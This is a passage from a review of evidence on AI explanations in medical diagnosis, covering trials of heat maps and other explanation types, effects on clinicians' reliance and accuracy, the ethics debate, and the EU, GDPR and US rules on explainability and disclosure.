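Heat maps and other feature attributions appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians usually rated them as clear and trustworthy, but the more rigorous studies rarely found that they improved decisions. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the AI's prediction alone.

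In another study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating real patients with suspected COVID-19. They did not change their diagnoses. This suggests that effects found in laboratory studies may not carry over to practice, but it provides little evidence about heat maps in particular, since the predictions had no effect either.

Explanations by example, such as counterfactual images and similar past cases, did best overall in the review, though only 11 studies tested them. The strongest of these studies randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts. The evidence on doctors' accuracy is more limited. In a study of 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based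 on similar cases. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when the software presented evidence for and against a diagnosis than when it gave a single prediction.

Six studies tested concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful about three-quarters of the time, but these ratings don't measure accuracy. Two studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison between types of explanation. Attribution methods did not help ten radiologists detect lesions in one study, while seven radiologists in the other scored lesions more accurately with concept-based explanations. Example-based and concept-based explanations have the better record and are worth testing further, but the studies had too few readers and differed too much in design to give hospitals a reason to prefer them yet.

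### Lung lesions and brain bleeds

Some trials have found that showing doctors where to look helps. Hatherley and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. With heat maps, they were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the same AI's predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as supporters of explanations hope. Predictions alone are the right baseline because the comparison then measures what the heat maps add.

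*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 125 doctors and medical trainees could detect bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans from 50 patients. They read each case in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice, and their performance improved, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

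The trial was published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its figures. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, this would raise accuracy to 88%. But this figure compares annotated advice with no AI, and only for cases where the advice was right. The fall in rejected advice is better evidence for the annotations. Participants could reject advice only if they received some, so that result must compare annotated advice with the plain prediction.

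Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, did more harm than overreliance. This is partly because the AI gave correct advice in 40 of the 50 cases and wrong advice in the other 10. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice would make six errors, while one who followed half of the wrong advice would make five. With a less accurate system, overreliance could be the larger problem.

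Underreliance does seem common in other tasks. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRI scans, heart traces and other tests before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

### Ten clinicians, ten different responses

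An average can hide large differences between doctors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with an explanation in the third. The model was a prototype network, so the explanation matched parts of the image to parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

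The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

With explanations, error fell for six of the ten clinicians, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Those who improved tended to say afterwards that the explanations had been helpful, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. One clinician, whose error rose by 4.4 days, stopped looking at the model's estimates and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Clinicians became slightly more confident in their own answers but did not trust the model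 any more than before.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat any stage unchanged, so they could not measure how much each person's error varied between sessions. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Even so, a hospital that looked only at the average error would not notice if an explanation made some of its staff less accurate.

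### When the advice is wrong

Explanations are supposed to help doctors notice a system's mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised survey, published in *JAMA* in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases, and some saw advice from a deliberately biased model. Jackson and colleagues count the survey among the six studies in which explanations had no effect on performance, and among those in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate.

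Explanations can also make mistakes more convincing. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which people given wrong AI advice did worse when the advice was explained than when it wasn't. Only six studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested this kind of safety. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps did not reduce the radiologists' overreliance on wrong suggestions, even when the software added numerical details. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result was not due to a poor explanation algorithm.

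A trial in which the AI is always right cannot detect such harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the AI's advice in the study was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

The largest recent trial of AI explanations in diagnosing skin disease found that they affected doctors and the public differently. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, who judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians, who listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. The system showed its prediction with either its confidence or an explanation, which could be similar images, a heat map or text written by a language model.

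*Nature Medicine* published the results in August 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), lay people became more accurate with every kind of explanation, but largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations made them more confident even when the model was wrong, and they often found vague reasons more convincing than specific ones. Physicians were better at resisting wrong advice and did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

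The format of a written explanation also affects doctors' decisions. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists used advice from a language model. The radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors use such lists all the time. A step-by-step argument may give a radiologist more claims to check against the image.

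### Why the results are so mixed

An explanation can change how often doctors follow an AI's advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The effect on their accuracy then depends on whether the doctor or the AI is usually right when the two disagree.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and at first disagrees with the AI on 30 of them. The table uses invented numbers to show how many correct diagnoses the doctor gains or loses overall by switching to the AI's answer in some of those 30 cases.

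| How the doctor responds | AI right in 20 of the 30 | AI right in 10 of the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches half the time | +5 | −5 |
| Switches 80% of the time, whether the AI is right or wrong | +8 | −8 |
| Switches 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% when it is wrong | +14 | +4 |

An explanation that is merely persuasive moves the doctor from the first row to the second. The doctor then makes three more correct diagnoses if the AI is usually right in these disagreements, and three fewer if it is usually wrong. So the same explanation could look helpful in one trial and harmful in another. Only an explanation that helps the doctor recognise the AI's mistakes, as in the last row, helps in both.

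Many explanations probably serve mainly to persuade. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an explained system more than an unexplained one and were more confident in their own diagnoses. This added trust and confidence helps only if the system's advice is good enough to justify it.

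Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, call it the "white box paradox" when convincing explanations lead people to trust wrong advice. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians in that study went along with the AI 86% of the time, even though some cases were chosen because the AI had got them wrong. That figure alone doesn't show that the explanations were responsible, since the clinicians might have gone along with the AI just as often without them.

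Another likely factor is whether the explanation lets the doctor check the answer. A radiologist can look at the marked spot on a head CT scan and see whether there is blood. A heat map of a brain tumour shows which areas the network relied on to grade it, but the neurosurgeon already knows where the tumour is and still has to work out which of its features mattered. This could explain why marks helped with brain bleeds and lung lesions but hardly at all with tumour grading. In the study of fetal age, one clinician complained that the software highlighted areas that "you cannot analyse" with the naked eye.

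The mammogram experiment shows that marking a location is not always enough. Marks also help doctors catch false alarms more than missed disease. If the AI marks a harmless shadow, the doctor can look at it and disagree, but if the AI overlooks a bleed, there may be no mark to check.

Expertise affects how often doctors follow AI advice and how much they can gain from it. Jackson and colleagues found that more experienced clinicians generally trusted AI less, and two studies found them less likely to follow wrong advice. Their lower trust protects them from the AI's errors but also means they gain less when it is right. In one study, explanations helped experts but not less experienced clinicians when the AI was uncertain, perhaps because the experts knew enough to judge the reasons. But in another study, experts who considered explanations useful performed worse.

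Reading an explanation also takes effort. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence but often added to their mental workload. The extra time can be small. In the study of fetal age, clinicians took an average of 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the head CT trial, correct advice with annotations did not significantly shorten reading time compared with no AI. A busy doctor may skip the explanation, in which case it can do little good. An eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite found that physicians looked no more closely at explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

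In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked clinical geneticists to diagnose genetic conditions from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, and the other also saw heat maps and scores for regions of the face. The geneticists found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnostic performance.

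When people see the AI's output also matters. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin trial relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion, and suggests asking them to commit to an initial diagnosis. Cabitza (2023), however, found that doctors were most accurate when they saw the AI's advice first. These findings are compatible, because seeing the advice first probably makes people follow it more, which helps when the system is usually right and harms them when it is wrong. To choose between the two orders, a hospital needs to know how often its system makes mistakes that its doctors would otherwise have avoided.

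### The system's record on similar cases

Software can tell users how reliable its answer is likely to be instead of explaining how it reached that answer. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. They guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 people and learned after each guess whether it was right.

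The AI was a random forest that was right in 80% of the cases. The researchers trained a decision tree to recognise where the forest tended to make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and for each new case the software could report how often the forest had been right about others in the same group.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
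| The prediction, after being told that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group with no AI. They also did better than the AI alone, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. A figure that changes from case to case gives doctors some idea of which predictions to doubt, whereas an overall accuracy of 80% is the same for every prediction.

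Showing the record on similar people helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score. The experiment could hardly have detected a difference between the two, because the researchers chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it. They also compared each group with the no-AI group, which they had recruited separately. The record on similar people added 2.5 percentage points compared with the prediction alone, but the published standard errors suggest that this difference could easily be due to chance.

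Either figure could also mislead people. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers had arranged for the figures to be low in four of these and high in the other four. People who saw either figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to follow the AI's mistakes when the figure was low, but more likely when it was high.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article from the same research group, recommends, based on this experiment, that clinical software show its record on similar cases. It says the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this claim well. In those cases, people who saw the record followed the AI slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not significant. Both groups followed the AI more often than people who saw neither.

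The idea is still worth testing with doctors, because a record on similar patients is easy to understand and a hospital can check it against its own data. The record would need enough past patients of each kind, and someone would have to decide which patients count as similar. Participants who saw the record did not report understanding the AI better than the others did, so people may be able to use a system more wisely without learning how it works.

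## What doctors and patients should be told, and what the law requires

If people can use a system well without knowing how it works, there may be no duty to explain it to them. The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works before using it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and doctors still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. London concludes that validated accuracy should be the first priority for clinical AI too.

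*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It names London as the leading figure on one side and the philosopher Luciano Floridi on the other. Floridi wants explainability to be a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good.

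### Whether doctors need the model's reasons

Theories about how diseases and treatments work have often been wrong in the history of medicine, so London trusts careful tests of results more than explanations of mechanism. He adds that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it leads to avoidable illness and death.

One objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why they chose it for this patient, even without knowing how it acts on the brain. They would notice if the patient was much older than anyone in the trials. A doctor using a black box does not know which facts about the patient produced the answer. Blackman and Veerapen reply that the doctor can still compare the patient with the people in the training data. This comparison works for age or ethnicity, which a developer can publish, but not for differences that nobody thought to record, such as the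 make of a scanner.

Another objection is that a pill contains the same drug in every hospital, while a model's inputs change from place to place. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. This case is a better argument for testing a model at each hospital than for explaining it, since an explanation of the model's reasoning would not have revealed the poor lighting.

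Durán and Jongsma (2021) also base trust on reliability. In their view, doctors are justified in trusting a black box if experts have validated it, it handles varied inputs, and it has a good record in use. They do not conclude that doctors must follow it, because a reliable result does not settle what is right for a particular patient.

The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk is a difficult case for this view. It would probably have stayed accurate at other hospitals that treated asthma patients in the same way, so a good record there would not have revealed the danger. London compares models with drugs, and drug trials measure patients' outcomes rather than the accuracy of predictions. Applied consistently, that standard requires much more evidence than a high AUROC. A trial in which the model influenced admissions could have exposed the danger, but only by putting patients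 at risk, whereas reading the model exposed it without that risk.

### Contesting a result and consenting to treatment

The opposing view is that doctors cannot contest a decision that nobody can explain, and patients cannot consent to it. This argument is stronger when the doctor has fewer other ways to check the model's output. If a black-box model diagnoses skin cancer, a biopsy can show that the diagnosis is wrong, even if nobody knows how the model reached it. An explanation matters more when a model predicts that a patient will die within a year, because no test can confirm or refute the prediction in time and the doctor can only question the model's inputs and reasoning.

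When doctors ask patients to consent to a treatment, they normally describe its benefits, its risks and the alternatives. Few patients learn how a laboratory test works before they act on its result. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained AI advice with an idiopathic diagnosis, in which doctors can name a disease but not its cause. Patients can still make a reasonable choice about treating such a disease if they know what the treatment is likely to do.

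Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many writers argue as if an unexplained system always decided alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against black boxes that advise a doctor. This distinction holds only if the doctor makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the software may pass on its conclusion when explaining the decision to a patient. The patient would then get a human explanation but not an independent judgement.

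### Counting missed patients

A readable model can make up for lower accuracy if it helps doctors catch enough of the patients it misses. Suppose 100 patients have a dangerous infection, and a black box misses 8 of them while a readable model misses 10. Doctors will notice some of the missed patients themselves. If they catch the same number with either model, the black box leaves two fewer patients undetected. Reading the model would have to help doctors catch two more patients to make the results equal, and at least three more to leave fewer undetected than the black box does.

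| Caught by doctors, of the black box's 8 misses | Patients still missed | Catches needed, of the readable model's 10 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 10 |

If doctors would catch half of the black box's eight misses, they would have to catch 70% of the readable model's misses for it to do at least as well. If they would catch all eight of the black box's misses, the readable model cannot do better.

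This is harder than it looks, because no alarm sounds for a missed patient. If the software shows its reasons only with an alarm, doctors have no reasons to read for these patients. Suppose the readable model gives no alarm for 10 patients it misses and, correctly, none for 800 patients without the infection. Even if it showed every calculation, doctors would have to read 810 of them to find the 10 missed patients, unless something else made them suspicious.

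Reading the model may do more good before the hospital starts using it. If a developer finds a misleading term, like the one for asthma, and correcting it lets the model detect three of the 10 patients it had missed, the model misses only 7. It then performs better than the black box even before any doctor reads it.

The calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that doctors act on every correct alarm. If reading the model leads them to dismiss a correct alarm, they need to catch another case to make up for it.

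A hospital may not know which model misses fewer patients. Researchers who tested each model on a separate group would need about 3,200 infected patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 8% and 10%. They would need fewer if they tested both models on the same patients. The real difference is often smaller than this for tables of patient data and often larger for images.

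### What clinicians ask for

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They preferred a box drawn around the finding together with a written report. But when the survey included false diagnoses, half of the participants trusted them.

Explanations also seem to influence clinicians' trust more than evidence of accuracy does. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 imaginary AI systems. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) mattered about as much as explainability. These figures depend on how much each factor varied between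 the scenarios, and trusting an imaginary system carries no risk. But if they hold in practice, a vendor could gain more trust by adding an explanation than by improving the model's accuracy.

The most detailed recent comparison of explanation types is Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They trained a neural network to predict whether ward patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Then they showed 39 nurses and physicians its predictions for five synthetic patients, with three kinds of explanation for each:

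- An attribution scored each measurement with integrated gradients.
- A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to differ for the patient to drop out of the top 5% of risk.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group, such as a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

All three types of explanation increased clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. Attributions had the largest effects, and nearly half the participants preferred to see several types together. Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions.

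The design probably favoured attributions. Each attribution display included every feature that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the others. The researchers measured influence by asking clinicians to rank the five most important features again after seeing each explanation, and an attribution practically supplies that ranking, unlike a counterfactual. All five patients were also at high risk, and a clinician had checked that they appeared to be. The study therefore shows which explanations clinicians like when the model's predictions are plausible, but not whether any of them would help clinicians reject a bad prediction.

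In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) found that the intensive care clinicians they interviewed did not see conflicting explanations as a major concern as long as the alert was accurate. They showed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia alerts for two deteriorating patients. For each alert, two methods had each picked out the three main factors. For one patient, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's own alarm, while none of the other method's factors matched it.

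That is sensible if the alert is all they need. However, the researchers chose only alerts that turned out to be correct, and a doctor on a ward doesn't know in advance which those are. Disagreement between explanations could matter more when the doctor is deciding whether to believe the alert.

Six of the interview participants said that the usefulness of an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. A nurse said that predicting when a bed will become free needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that resembles another lung disease. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians learn from experience whether the tool is useful.

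In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician described opening the explanation only when the prediction differed from their own impression. This would save time, but nobody would examine the reasons when the clinician and the software make the same mistake.

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that the two groups wanted to share different information. The experts stressed technical details and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know what to do with an output in their own setting, and said they had little legal or organisational support when a system was wrong or uncertain.

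### Preferred explanations and better decisions

None of these studies shows that giving clinicians the explanations they prefer improves their decisions. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* suggests that clinicians can like an explanation and still make many poor decisions. Its ten clinicians judged whether COVID-19 patients needed to go into hospital, with help from an AI whose predictions the researchers had arranged to be wrong exactly half the time. The clinicians preferred SHAP because it was simple, and they followed the AI 86% of the time. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones.

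This figure has two limitations. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not always the best decision. They also showed the correct predictions first, which may have made the clinicians more trusting. Even so, the clinicians' satisfaction with SHAP is not evidence that it helped them find the errors.

The accuracy trials described earlier also give reason for caution, so a hospital should use preferences to decide how to present explanations, not as proof that explanations help. Preferences still matter, because doctors may ignore an explanation they dislike. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that doctors learn what evidence supports an output, how uncertain it is, what its limits are and how it bears on the decision, and this is a reasonable minimum. The details would differ by specialty.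 An endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, while a pathologist may need to trace the output to features of the tissue.

### What patients ask for

Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than health professionals assumed, as long as a person oversaw the AI.

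EndoAI (2026) describes a larger survey, published in *JAMA Network Open*, in which people chose between pairs of imaginary appointments for a rash. About 3,000 people each judged 12 appointments, giving 36,000 ratings. They trusted an appointment more when a clinician was present, when some form of governance applied to the AI, and when they learned that its training data were representative. Patients can understand these facts without knowing how the model computed its answer.

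Patients may also want different explanations than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied with counterfactuals than physicians were. Counterfactuals are short and concern the patient personally, which may explain their appeal, but they are also easy to mistake for medical advice. Satisfaction ratings would not detect this misunderstanding, and real patients may respond differently from stand-ins.

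Even accurate information may not reach everyone. Ankolekar notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding or understanding health information. Polished explanations, on the other hand, can be too convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also persuade them that the AI's is wrong.

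*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling patients plainly what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. Doctors should also separate the software's estimate from their own recommendation. In the invented risk model, a doctor might tell a patient with both signs: "The software puts your risk of dying at 45%. In the past, about 45 of every 100 patients like you died. I recommend intensive care because your blood pressure is low and your lactate is high." The patient learns how serious the situation is and can question the doctor's reasons, which would still be good even if the estimate came from a black box.

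Doctors also have legal reasons for wanting explanations. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that some doctors order extra tests or refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against negligence claims. An explanation could help a doctor document why they followed or rejected the software's advice, but it could also count against them if they overlooked a warning in it.

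### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems. Most diagnostic software belongs to this group because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Annex III of the Act adds other systems based on their use, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, decides who is eligible for public health services or sets the price of health insurance.

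Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and known limits, but need to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and overrule it.

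*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the Act as requiring every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning, but the Act's articles require less than that. A developer could argue that a well-tested black box with clear instructions and an accurate measure of uncertainty gives doctors what they need.

The Act does not require a readable model, and Article 14 refers to interpretation tools, so a post-hoc explanation could form part of a developer's compliance. It is unsettled how faithful the explanation would have to be. One that misdescribed the model could count against the developer, because it would stop doctors from interpreting the output correctly. Official European standards may eventually settle this, since the Act presumes that systems following them comply. But according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only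 one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

Developers also have more time than the original Act gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it in July, sets these dates:

| Systems | Date from which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
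| Already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The last row may cover software in many public hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities. The amendment removed machinery, but not medical devices, from the products to which these duties apply directly. The European Commission can now limit particular duties where the law on a product already gives equal protection, so it could still reduce the duties for medical devices.

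Patients get less from the Act than doctors do. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that significantly affect them and that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could therefore demand an explanation if triage software sent them to the back of the queue, but not if a diagnostic black box misread their scan. The Annex III limit also applies to a hospital's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them.

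Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, and the July amendment did not change it. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then. It is also unsettled whether a hospital would need a post-hoc explanation to comply with Article 86. Because the article concerns the decision and the system's role in it, a doctor's own account might be enough if the doctor really made the decision.

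### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a related right since 2018. Under Article 15, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and she wanted to know how the check worked.

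The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court handling the case, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

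Post-hoc explanations vary in how well they fit the ruling. For a patient with both signs in the invented model, the statement "with normal lactate, your risk would have been 15% instead of 45%" is the kind of information the court had in mind. The formula might fail because most patients would not understand it, even though a statistician could. The words "actually applied" are a problem for a surrogate that matches a model's outputs using different features, since it would describe a procedure that nobody applied. It is unsettled whether a list of SHAP scores would pass, because the scores come from the real model but few patients could tell what they mean.

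The right to an explanation is limited in medicine because Article 22 of the GDPR defines the relevant decisions as those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects. If a doctor reviews the software's advice and makes the decision, the patient may not have this right, even if the doctor nearly always agrees with the software.

An earlier ruling by the same court may limit this effect. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. Producing a risk score that doctors almost always followed might therefore count as an automated decision. But both cases concerned credit, and it is unsettled how much a doctor would have to rely on a score for the rule to apply.

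### The FDA and software that doctors can review

In the United States, the question of explanation affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
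- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it cannot qualify for the exemption, no matter how faithful its heat map is. The last condition matters for programs that work from patient records, such as a tool that suggests treatments.

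The FDA's guidance on this law, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its method works, and what data they used to develop and test it. It also recommends showing the professional relevant facts about the patient, including whether any data are missing. The guidance is not binding, and it does not require a readable model.

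A post-hoc explanation alone would probably not satisfy the condition. SHAP scores could show that lactate contributed most to a recommendation of intensive care, but a doctor reviewing the basis for that recommendation would also want to know what evidence links high lactate to benefit from intensive care. It is unsettled whether SHAP scores combined with such evidence would be enough for a black-box model. A simple points score that cites the studies behind it is much more likely to satisfy the condition.

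Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. The agency has authorised many image-reading black boxes as devices, and no general rule requires them to explain each output. The test therefore encourages developers to make software reviewable without giving doctors a right to an explanation.

### Facts about predictive tools in US health records

Another US rule concerned the tool as a whole instead of single predictions. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer will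 maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

The government is now withdrawing these requirements. On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, completed a deregulation rule, HTI-5, that removes both the 31 attributes and the duty to manage risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, describes the change as the end of AI "model cards" for decision support. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule also cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven others. The final rule is milder than the version ONC proposed in December 2025, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*.

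The old requirements still apply for now. The new rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its scheduled official publication on 28 October, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027.

The disclosure rule required the kind of information that Durán and Jongsma's argument relies on, such as how well a tool had performed and for whom. A post-hoc explanation of why a tool gave a particular patient a high risk would not have satisfied it. Doctors also need this information to check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data, as Blackman and Veerapen suggested in reply to critics of black boxes. The case for accepting unexplained models is therefore weaker where developers can withhold it.

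Developers can still publish the facts voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them before buying a tool. A large hospital group may be able to insist on getting them and check the figures against its own patients. A small hospital has less bargaining power and fewer patients to test a tool on, so it will often have to rely on the vendor's claims about how well the tool works.
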